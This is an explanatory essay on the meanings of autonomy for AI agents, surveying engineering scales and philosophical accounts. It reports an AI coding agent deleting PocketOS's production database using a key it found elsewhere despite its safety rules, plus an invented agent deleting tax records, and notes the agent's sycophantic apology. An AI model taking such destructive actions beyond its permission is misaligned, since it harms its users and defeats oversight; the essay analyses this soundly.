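# What autonomy means for an AI system, and what it takes to show that a particular system has it

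## What people claim when they call an AI autonomous

Autonomy comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and it first meant a city's right to live under its own laws. Philosophers later used the word for people who direct their lives by their own reasons, and engineers use it for machines that work without an operator. People use both senses when they talk about artificial intelligence, and they tend to use the word when something has gone wrong and they want to explain who or what was responsible.

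Suppose a manager at a small firm gives an AI system access to the firm's account with a cloud provider. On Friday evening, the manager types a single instruction to cut the monthly bill by a fifth. The system lists what the firm pays for, finds a database that no program has opened in forty days, and deletes it, which saves $1,900 a month. The database held the records the firm uses to prepare its quarterly tax return. On Monday, the manager tells the owner that the AI "acted on its own".

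The manager may mean only that nobody was in the office to supervise the system and it did not stop to ask. Technical writers usually mean something close to this, operational autonomy, which is the extent to which a system does its task without human involvement while it runs. For instance, the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) equates autonomy with "self-action" and treats an agent that often pauses for approval as having little of it.

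Or the manager may mean that nobody ordered the deletion. The instruction mentioned a bill but not the database. An act can lack orders without lacking supervision, and vice versa. A nightly backup program runs unsupervised but does exactly what a programmer wrote it to do. The manager could have stayed late on Friday and watched the deletion go through too fast to stop, and it would still have been unordered.

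A stronger claim is that the goal was the system's own. This looks false on the facts given, since the manager's aim was to save money and the system chose deleting the database as a step towards it. A derived goal is one that a system has only because people designed, trained or instructed it to have it, and philosophers disagree about whether such a goal can ever become the system's own. The manager would have had at least some evidence for the claim if the system had ignored the bill and spent the weekend copying the firm's files to a server nobody had mentioned.

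The most demanding reading is that the system acted for reasons it accepted, having weighed the saving against the risk of losing something valuable by standards it held as its own. That would be self-government, or directing one's conduct by one's own reasons, values or principles, which is what most philosophers mean by autonomy. The system's log might contain a line such as "no traffic for forty days, safe to remove". This would prove that the system put a reason into words, but not that the reason led to the deletion or was in any sense the system's own.

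A real incident in April 2026 closely resembled the invented one. Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that a coding agent had wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage, which turned out to serve the live database. The cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data.

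Crane's phrase fits the claim that nobody ordered the deletion. It fits less well with the claim that nobody was supervising the agent, if ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* is right that Crane was monitoring it at the time and could not stop the deletion. Neither Farrant nor Live Science mentions the monitoring, and watching a nine-second event is not much of a safeguard anyway. The agent's goal was to clear an obstacle in a routine task that PocketOS had given it.

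When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent also wrote an apology that included the sentence "I decided to do it on my own". The apology is poor evidence of what led to the deletion, because the agent wrote it after the loss, at the request of the person who suffered it. As Live Science points out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and earlier studies have found agents to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what will please them.

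### Automatic and autonomous

Plenty of machines, such as thermostats, run unsupervised for years without anyone calling them autonomous. People usually distinguish autonomous machines by how much their designers decided in advance. *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), by Thomas Christian Bächle of the Berlin internet institute HIIG, sorts machines into three groups on this basis. An automatic system reacts when a quantity crosses a threshold. An automated system follows detailed rules that people have written for the situations they foresaw. An autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and can adapt to situations for which nobody specified the steps.

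Each has a counterpart in the cloud example. The firm could have set a switch that turns off any server after thirty idle days. It could have paid a programmer for a long script with exceptions for payroll, backups and tax records. Instead, it specified a result and let the AI system decide how to achieve it. The script might also delete the wrong thing, but someone could then find the faulty rule and the person who wrote it, whereas the AI system may have no such rule.

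On this account, an autonomous system has freedom in how it reaches its goals. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) traces the engineering use of the word to this meaning. Factory automation fixed both the goals and the steps, and engineers called a system "autonomous" if it had some flexibility about the steps, though its goals still came from outside. The paper argues that "autonomous driving" should be called "automated driving", because people still set the goals and the rules.

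Official definitions of autonomy differ. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in bidt's *Autonomous systems*, reserves the word for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. The EU AI Act requires much less. *Recital 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", together with some ability to operate without human intervention. The system that deleted the tax records meets the EU definition. It doesn't meet the ISO one unless somebody can show that it could have dropped the goal of cutting the bill and taken up another. Two people can therefore agree about everything the system did and still disagree about whether it was autonomous, because they are using different definitions.

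### Models, agents and configurations

In the example so far, "the AI system" has been a loose term for several things, the central one being a language model. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot delete anything by itself.

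An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An "AI agent" is usually a language model with tools that acts over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, picks out the commands in the model's output, runs them, and feeds the results back as new text. The model then produces the next command. In the cloud example, the first command would list the firm's databases, the next might look up when each was last used, and a later one would delete databases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs to check with a person.

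No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and notes that leading companies still stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also defines an AI agent as having "a degree of autonomy". Under either definition, "the agent was autonomous" is trivially true, at least to a degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids this problem by separating what an agent can do from how far it operates without its user. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, however long it runs without its user. If it is given a web browser but has to ask before each step, it can do more, with less autonomy.

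This is why a claim about a system has to be a claim about its configuration, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and supervision. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside a coding product named Cursor. Crane's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* supplies much of the rest. PocketOS had written its own safety rules for the agent. The digital key allowed deletion, Railway's interface carried out the deletion with no confirmation step, and the latest backups were in the same block of storage as the original data. Some critics replied that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. Crane answered that nobody gave the agent that access and that it had found the key. Both sides were arguing about the configuration. The same model could have produced the same command without deleting any data if the key had not allowed deletion, or if the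 command had triggered a prompt that only a person could answer.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Miles McCain and colleagues report on Claude Code, a coding agent whose default settings require the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. McCain and colleagues conclude that autonomy emerges from the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's oversight, rather than being a fixed property of the model. This conclusion is persuasive for operational autonomy, which is the sense they mean. It is less obvious for self-government, which some philosophers would look for inside the system, regardless of its permissions.

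### Three claims about one deletion

Suppose the firm's owner doubts the manager's remark that the AI acts on its own, and asks the manager to defend it. The manager could be defending any of three claims.

The possibility claim is that some machine could be autonomous. In the example, this means that someone could build a machine, perhaps very unlike the firm's agent, that deletes a database autonomously. The claim is not about the firm's agent or what happened on Friday.

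The system claim is that a particular system, as built and configured, is autonomous. In this example, the system is the agent in the firm's account, with its model, its one-line instruction, permission to delete and nobody assigned to check it. The claim is often about capacity, meaning what the system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it ever does it.

The act claim is that a system did one particular thing autonomously, for example that the agent deleted the database on its own on Friday evening. If it turned out that a colleague had approved the deletion from home, the manager would have to give up this claim, at least in the sense that nobody was supervising the agent.

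Each claim can involve any of the four everyday senses, so the manager's remark could mean a dozen different things. Some are dull and plainly true, such as that an agent can run over a weekend with nobody watching. Others would be remarkable if true, such as that this agent deleted the database for reasons it accepted as its own.

People often offer evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another, sometimes just by applying the word "autonomous" to a different noun. In the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, the entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) first describes "an autonomous AI coding agent" and then the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete. The first phrase classifies a product, while the second is a claim about what the agent did during nine seconds in April. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and does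 not present the entry as its official view, so the wording matters little in this case, but human writers also confuse the two claims in this way.

### Responsibility, credit and moral status

The confusion does the most harm when people assign responsibility. After an accident, people want an attribution, a decision about whose act it was, in fact or in law, and "the AI did it on its own" sounds like one. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how much the phrase influences people. They gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI takes money by hacking bank accounts, and varied who had decided what. Participants then rated how much blame the AI and its user each deserved, from 0 to 100.

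| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User set the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| User set the goal, AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

Most of the blame shifted once the AI chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, though with just over fifty people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If these judgments carry over to real cases, the weak claim that nobody ordered the act is enough to shift most of the blame, and the much stronger claim that the goal was the AI's own adds little. The manager in the example therefore has a motive to stress that nobody mentioned the database. Another of the experiments added the company that developed the AI to the story, and participants blamed the user less, while their view of the AI hardly changed.

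*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a rule for how people ought to assign blame, which disregards both ownership and where the goal came from. An agent is autonomous only if it has no mandate, meaning an authorization to act on someone's behalf that the person can revoke. While a mandate is in force, the person the agent works for is responsible for what it does. By this rule, the firm's agent was never autonomous, whatever it chose to delete, because the firm could withdraw its authorization. The rule is easy to check, but it helps less with the firm's likely dispute over whether an instruction to cut a bill authorized the agent to delete a database. Who must pay for the loss is a separate legal question.

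Credit raises the same problem. If the agent had found a harmless saving that the firm's engineers had missed for years, the manager might be slower to insist that it acted on its own. Credit, like blame, is given for particular acts, so it needs an act claim. Praise for what a system can generally do does not settle who deserves credit for one discovery.

A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. That doesn't depend on what it has done, so the relevant claim of autonomy is about the system rather than a particular action. Undemanding senses of autonomy don't establish moral status, since a thermostat runs unattended and nobody owes it anything for that. Some philosophers hold that self-government gives a being a claim to respect. Others base moral status on the ability to suffer. On their view, an AI could matter morally without being autonomous in any sense, and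 even one that was autonomous in every sense might not matter morally.

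## Autonomy as working without human involvement

Engineers usually treat autonomy as a relation between a system, a task and the people who supervise it. The firm's cloud agent had a lot of operational autonomy in cutting the bill, because nobody did anything after the manager typed the instruction. It would have very little in paying the bill if an accountant had to confirm each payment. Autonomy also comes in degrees. The manager could have told the agent to ask for approval before every deletion, only before deleting a database, or never.

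People can also observe this kind of autonomy, at least in part, because a log can record when an agent stopped to ask and who answered. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a proposal for supply chain systems, relies on such records, made automatically, to keep rating a system's autonomy while the system is in use. This is a large advantage over the more philosophical senses of the word, since two people who disagree about whether a machine could ever have reasons of its own can still read the same log and count the same approvals. A firm can then use the count to decide whether someone should be on call.

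On this view, an autonomous machine can still be under human control. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, urged the military to use more autonomy and stressed that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012). Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) reproduces the Board's definition, which covers any capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within specified boundaries, "self-governing" (the Board's quotation marks).

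### From undersea robots to self-driving cars

The best-known early scale of automation came from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how control of remotely operated vehicles depends on the degree of automation. Divers were reaching their depth limits, but nobody could yet build a robot to do varied work on the seabed alone. Engineers therefore needed a way to describe arrangements in which people and machines shared the work, and Sheridan and Verplank's scale described them in ten levels.

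Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built on earlier work in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which describes ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the second the computer offers a full set of options. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

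The best-known levels of automation are for cars. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels by how the person and the system divide the driving. At Level 0, the person does all of it. At Level 1, the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system works only in the conditions it was designed for, such as slow traffic on a motorway. It must detect when it is about to leave them, and a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system is also limited to certain conditions, but it can bring the car to a safe stop without help, so the person may be asleep. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typical human driver could.

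These levels apply to features rather than to whole cars. One car might have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 system for traffic jams, and the driver's role would change during a trip. The levels also don't measure skill. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, because they encounter so few situations. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology than these shuttles do.

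The driving standard also complicates the claim that people can observe autonomy. According to SAE International, the information needed to assign a level "cannot be empirically derived". The level depends on the roles that the manufacturer designed and explained to the user, and it stays the same even if the system malfunctions or the driver neglects to watch the road. Someone who sees a car cross a city without the driver touching the wheel can't tell whether the feature is Level 2 or Level 4. They can see how much the person did on that trip, which is evidence for an act claim, but supporting a system claim also requires the design documents.

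SAE's engineers discourage the word "autonomous". Nicols, a specialist in driving automation, told Mobility Engineering that the word could suggest that a car has its own decision-making process, "almost like a self-governance".

Zeigler's 1990 scale is closer to that stronger meaning. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) describes its three levels. A system at the first level achieves the objectives that people set for it. At the second it can adapt to changes in its environment, and at the third it develops its own objectives. The third level has little to do with supervision, since a system could propose new objectives while a person approved or rejected each one. Adewumi and colleagues call an AI fully autonomous only if it is at the third level and also has no responsible human oversight.

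### One request at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* applies the engineering view to language-model agents. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. To isolate the effect of that role, it describes one agent at all five levels, with the same model, computer, and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

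A user who is an *operator* plans and does the research, and the agent helps on demand. The agent might suggest search terms when the user opens a browser, summarize a report when the user clicks a button, or offer to complete a line of code. It takes no action that the user hasn't asked for or accepted.

A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the tasks, perhaps giving the agent the reports to read and keeping the data analysis for themselves. If the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth paying for. The user can also take over any of the agent's tasks partway through.

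When the user is a *consultant*, the agent does most of the planning and the work. It asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause it, comment on its findings, or tell it to wait to work on the data until they have agreed on the research questions. But the user can't directly take over or rewrite the agent's work, and has to ask for changes.

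The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck or needs permission. It shows its plan without inviting comments, chooses the datasets, and asks for a password when it needs one. This level differs most clearly from the previous one at the end of the task, when the agent picks a bulleted format for the report and asks the user for a yes or no. An agent that consults its user might instead ask what the report should look like.

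An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. If the agent runs into an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it, and eventually delivers a finished report.

The firm's cloud agent was at the observer level or close to it. The firm could have moved it to the approver level by adding a rule that the cloud provider carries out a deletion only after a person confirms it. That would change the configuration but not the model or the instruction to cut the bill. This is why *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls autonomy a design decision, separate from capability. It also proposes that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent operates. A certificate would cover one set of specifications in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it after a change such as adding a tool that can alter a database.

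The five descriptions are untested sketches. They make it plausible that one model could work at every level, but not that it would work well at each. An approver-level agent has to know which actions are serious enough to need approval, and the paper lists this as an open problem. A firm can use a fixed rule instead, such as one about deletions, but fixed rules cover only the dangers the firm has anticipated. The level also depends on what the user does, since someone who approves every request without reading it is in practice an observer.

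### Capability and permission

A working example comes from the oil company ExxonMobil. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system twice, from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. One of the systems maintains data from drilling sensors. When an employee asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to other agents that locate the gap, read the logs to find the cause, and start a job to fill in the missing data.

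Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4 because it can break a goal into steps and coordinate them. That would make it technically feasible to run at A4, where people set goals and limits but don't supervise the steps. The company runs it at A3, with a person who monitors the results and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues add that the system could also run at A2, where it would only recommend repairs and people would carry them out, and that it would still be rated C4.

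However, they don't separate the two ratings completely. They let capability limit permission, so a C1 system, which only returns a result when called, can be rated no higher than A1. This rules out a highly autonomous calculator agent, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows. The limit seems wrong as a description of operational autonomy, since simple systems can work alone on simple tasks, as the airport shuttles do, but it is sensible advice for a company deciding who should run a complicated workflow.

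The method that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it reached a target score, it would be at the observer level. If not, they would let a user approve actions, then answer questions, and so on, until it reached the score. The agent's level would depend on the least help with which it did so. A careless agent that never asks for anything and usually fails would get a low level, or none. Yet by the paper's own definition it is highly autonomous, because its designers built it to run without a user. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is useful to know but isn't the same as how much involvement its design calls for.

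### Knowing when to hand over

An agent generally moves up the user-role scale by involving people less. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) proposes a six-level scale on which one step up is learning when to involve people.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | A factory arm repeats a fixed sequence, even if a part is missing |
| L1, support | A grammar checker suggests corrections for the user to approve |
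| L2, occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles |
| L3, limited autonomy | A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| L4, full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence, and supervisors can override it |
| L5, full autonomy | A digital farm manager runs planting, irrigation and harvests and revises its long-term strategy without oversight |

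At L2, a system works alone on a well-defined part of a task. At L3, it also decides when to return control to a person. The vacuum may need a person because it is stuck. The surgical robot has to recognize when it should stop stitching, even though it could physically continue. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) draws the same distinction between L2 and L3, and places the agents it studied at L2 because they could send emails and manage files but couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them.

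The two scales can therefore rank the same agent very differently. The firm's cloud agent was near the top of the user-role scale because it worked all weekend without asking anyone anything. If it was unable to recognize that it didn't know what the database was for, it was only at L2 on Mirsky's scale. One missed handover doesn't prove that it lacked this ability, since a system may have an ability and fail to use it. The firm would have to check what the agent did in other cases where it lacked the information to decide safely.

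How much information a system needs about its own limits to reach L3 depends on the task. A Level 3 car also has to recognize its limits, but its engineers can list many of them as roads, speeds and weather conditions for the car to check. Nobody can make such a list for every database a firm might own. An agent with an open-ended task would need some way to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and that ability is a property of the system, so reorganizing the staff would not provide it.

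Mirsky is mainly interested in systems that refuse instructions for good reasons. A guide dog will not step into the road in front of a car, even if its handler tells it to, and Mirsky wants robots that can do the same. Some people object that a robot's refusal isn't really disobedience, because developers programmed it. Mirsky replies that the robot disobeys its user, not its developers. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) has a similar example, in which a passenger can't make a self-driving car ignore traffic laws because its developers built in the goal of obeying them. The car is independent of its passenger but does what its developers intended. If autonomy is a relation, it makes little sense to call a system autonomous without saying whom it is independent of.

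### Control over one's own activity

Whether a machine is supervised depends on the people around it. Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, starts from the machine instead and defines autonomy as control over oneself or over some relevant aspect of one's activity. To a first approximation, something lacks autonomy if outside forces control what it does.

An autonomous thing doesn't have to control everything that affects it. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of a footballer taking a free kick in the wind. The player can't control the wind but can allow for it, or even use it to bend the ball into the goal, so the kick is still under the player's control. Similarly, the cloud agent doesn't control which databases the firm owns or what they cost, but it has some control over the bill if it can find out these facts and change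 its plan to suit them.

A fatal accident that Wheeler discusses shows that reducing supervision of a system need not give it more control. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. Uber's engineers had left emergency braking out of its control because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake erratically. Removing the safety driver would have reduced supervision of the car without giving it any more control over its brakes.

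Control also comes in degrees, and Wheeler takes three dimensions of it from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The first is how far a system's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, so that two systems built alike may act differently. The second is how far those mechanisms arise within the system rather than being designed from outside. Wheeler's example is a computer simulation in which each bird follows three simple rules about its neighbours, and the birds form a flock that none of the rules describes. The third is how far the system can examine and change its own mechanisms. A system that scores higher on these dimensions is more autonomous, whether or not anyone is watching it.

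On this account, a firm could make its agent more autonomous by giving it a way to learn from its mistakes, even with a supervisor always present, but not just by removing the supervisor. Wheeler still accepts the engineering sense of autonomy, and calls self-driving cars and weapons autonomous in a milder sense because people cede control to them. He thinks a fully autonomous system would also have to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience, which goes well beyond anything on the driving or user-role scales.

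### The wind-up toy

If autonomy were only the absence of human involvement, a wind-up toy crossing the floor unsupervised would have plenty of it, yet few people would call the toy autonomous. Critics can also point to the firm's agent. Suppose an employee watches it all Friday afternoon and goes home at six. Its configuration has changed, but nothing inside the machine has. It seems odd that a system could become more self-governing because an employee went home.

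Most of the scales have a way to exclude the toy. SAE International doesn't count ordinary cruise control as driving automation, because it holds a speed without responding to events on the road. Mirsky puts the factory arm at L0 although nobody is steering it. The user-role scale covers only agents, and a toy isn't an agent. These exclusions are reasonable, but each adds a condition about the machine. Operational autonomy, as engineers use the idea, is the absence of human involvement in a task that requires some response to circumstances.

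Defenders of the scales can, however, accept the point about the departing employee. A swimming pool becomes more dangerous when the lifeguard leaves, even though the water is the same. Just as pool operators need to know whether a lifeguard is there, people who run agents need to know who can stop the agents. Engineers developed the scales for such practical decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the user-role levels to judge how strictly an organization should govern an agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as a choice about the user's role in the work, which the law sometimes limits by requiring that a person make a particular decision.

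This reply succeeds, but anyone who relies on it must accept that a high level is no evidence that a machine has reasons or values of its own, since the level can rise because an employee went home. A company that calls its agent "fully autonomous" based on such a scale has told its customers how little they will need to do, and perhaps how much could go wrong before anyone notices.

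## Autonomy as governing oneself by one's own reasons

As most philosophers use the word, autonomy depends on how people relate to the motives behind their own actions, so an office worker isn't more autonomous on days when the boss is away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the proposed conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that people's desires and values be in some sense their own. For example, a drug addict may be very competent at planning how to get the next dose but still wish the desire for it would go away.

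These conditions usually describe a capacity. A hostage still has the capacity for self-government, as Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) point out in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, whereas a baby has only the potential to develop it.

### Kant's self-given law

Immanuel Kant made autonomy central to ethics in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argues that causes work according to laws, and that the will is a kind of cause, since choices make things happen. Even a free will must therefore follow some law. But a will isn't free if something outside it supplies the law, and Kant counts a person's own desires as outside the will, since nobody chooses to be hungry. A free will must therefore follow a law that it gives itself.

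Such a law can't depend on anything that only some people happen to want. Kant concludes that it can only require people to act on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money with a false promise to repay it fails this test, because nobody would lend if everybody made such promises. Self-government and morality are therefore the same thing for Kant. Many later philosophers separate them and use "personal autonomy" to mean directing any part of one's life, including choices that morality neither requires nor forbids.

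Kant's account sets three conditions. The agent acts on general principles, it can check whether everyone could follow them, and it obeys them because its own reason requires it to. A language-model agent seems to meet the first two fairly well. If the firm's manager asked it whether every company's agent could delete any database it didn't recognize, it would probably write a sensible answer. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it meets the third. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price. The customers can't tell from the price whether he does so on principle or only because honesty is good for business. It would be just as hard to tell whether an agent kept its promises on principle or only because its developers had rewarded promise-keeping.

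### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's account, first published in 1971, doesn't require morality. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) illustrates it with Sharon, who enjoys smoking marijuana but thinks she would be a better mother if she stopped. Her desire to smoke is a first-order desire. Her desire to be rid of it is a second-order desire, which is a desire about her desires. If she wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He calls a creature without any second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

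In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) says a desire does not in itself give a person a reason to act, but only the problem of whether to accept it. He imagines being struck by a desire to kill his beloved son. Because he rejects the desire, he would have no reason at all to act on it, not even a weak one outweighed by his love. Frankfurt says a person's will is free when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by, whatever caused this harmony, and he allows that the cause might even be blind chance. This seems to leave open that a machine's will could be free if the harmony came from its training, though some philosophers think deliberate design is a special case.

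People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and they try to revive the desire if it fades. Caring therefore takes more than a free will, since a person may willingly flick a crumb off the table and not mind losing the desire to do so.

According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), Gerald Dworkin requires that people identify with their desires after critical reflection, and adds the condition that nothing has influenced this process in a way that makes it "alien to the individual". If a hypnotist had made Sharon approve of her smoking, her approval would not make the smoking autonomous.

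The best-known objection to these accounts is that they lead to a regress. If Sharon's desire to smoke needs the approval of a second-order desire before it counts as hers, the second-order desire seems to need approval from a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that this was arbitrary. Frankfurt then compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and found no conflict could check again, but stopping isn't arbitrary. By 1992 he thought this reply was inadequate too, and he proposed that a person need only be satisfied with their higher-order desires, meaning that the person has no tendency to change them. Satisfaction needs no further approval because it is only the absence of that tendency.

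This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why the desires at the top count as the person's own. Effective brainwashing might leave someone perfectly satisfied with their desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's structural reply to the regress with a procedural one from philosophers such as Dworkin and John Christman. The procedural reply can rule out brainwashing because it considers how the approval came about, but its defenders must then say which influences are acceptable without defining them as "the ones that leave people autonomous". The regress also matters to engineers. A developer can make an agent review its plans and then review those reviews, but if the first review wasn't the agent's own, it is hard to see why the second would be.

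### Responding to reasons

Other philosophers care more about whether an agent can respond to reasons than about layers of desire. On these accounts, people govern themselves only if their motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version. *Against Coercion* (2026) borrows a weak form of responsiveness from them, which requires only that the agent would, in at least one other situation, recognize a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) interprets this to mean that the agent understands and accepts how it makes moral decisions.

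Shakespeare's Othello is a difficult case for these accounts. He kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Even if he was too jealous to respond to any evidence of her innocence, he still seems to have governed himself, though terribly. Christman and others therefore require only that people can respond to their own reasoning. This means being able to work out what follows from their beliefs and desires and adjust their motives to fit, which Othello could do even with false beliefs.

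Philosophers also classify accounts of autonomy by what they require besides the right psychology. On a procedural account, autonomous people can have any values, as long as they came to hold or endorse them in the right way. A substantive account adds requirements about what people value or how independent they are. On a relational account, autonomy consists partly in a person's social position. Rubel and colleagues describe a relational example from Marina Oshana, in which a wife freely chose to be subservient and, on reflection, is still happy with her choice. Oshana denies that the wife is autonomous, because she has no say in major decisions and lacks the skills and connections to change her situation.

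### Testing the conditions on an agent

The table applies these conditions to an agent like the one in the firm's cloud account.

| Account | Condition | A present language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | Acts on general principles and can check whether everyone could follow them | Looks met, at least in what it writes |
| Kant | Obeys them because its own reason requires it | Behaviour can't settle this |
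| Frankfurt | Wants a particular desire to be the one that moves it | It can say so, but behaviour can't settle whether it is true |
| Frankfurt, on caring | Works to keep its commitments alive over time | Looks unmet without some form of memory |
| Dworkin | Endorses its desires after reflection that nothing has made alien to it | Disputed, since training shaped the reflection too |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Would act differently if it had a good reason, in at least some situations | Looks met |
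| Fischer and Ravizza | Acts from a process that is its own | Behaviour can't settle this |
| Christman and others | Can revise its motives in the light of its own reasoning | Met for plans, mostly unmet for what it learned in training |
| Oshana | Has real power to run its own life, whatever others want | Unmet |

Weak responsiveness to reasons is the easiest condition to test. The firm could copy its cloud account, label the unused database "tax records, needed in October", and give the agent the same instruction. If the agent now left the database alone, the label would have changed its behaviour. Agents constantly respond this way, for instance when they change code after reading an error message. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) counts a system as responsive if it adjusts its behaviour to new information or reasons, but a navigation app does that when it reroutes a driver around a traffic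 jam. Comparing how many kinds of reason systems can respond to, and how reliably, is more informative. PocketOS's agent deleted the data despite the written safety rules it had been given. It may still have been weakly responsive to reasons, but weak responsiveness doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow such rules.

*Against Coercion* argues that a model couldn't handle demanding conversations without tracking its users' reasons, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. One answer is that it may not have reasons of its own. The manager's wish to save money reaches the agent as text, and the agent's skill in acting on it doesn't imply that the agent wants anything for itself.

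The unmet conditions in the table depend on the configuration. The firm's agent starts each job from the same model, so nothing it resolves to do on Friday will affect what it does on Monday unless the surrounding software saves a note. It can abandon a plan halfway through, but its reasoning doesn't usually change the model's parameters, which hold what it learned in training. The firm can also rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off at any time. A developer could give the agent a better memory or a way to retrain itself. Meeting Oshana's condition would be harder, since people would have to give up their power over the agent.

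An agent's statements about its own motives are much harder to assess. Suppose the agent writes in its log "I would rather be careful than cheap" and then doesn't delete the database. The log alone can't show that the sentence led to the act, since the agent's training might have produced both. A language model uses its earlier output as input when it continues, so the sentence could well have had some effect. To find out, someone would have to change the sentence, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the agent then deleted the database. Even a clear effect would prove only that the words made a difference, as the manager's instruction did, and not that they expressed a second-order volition.

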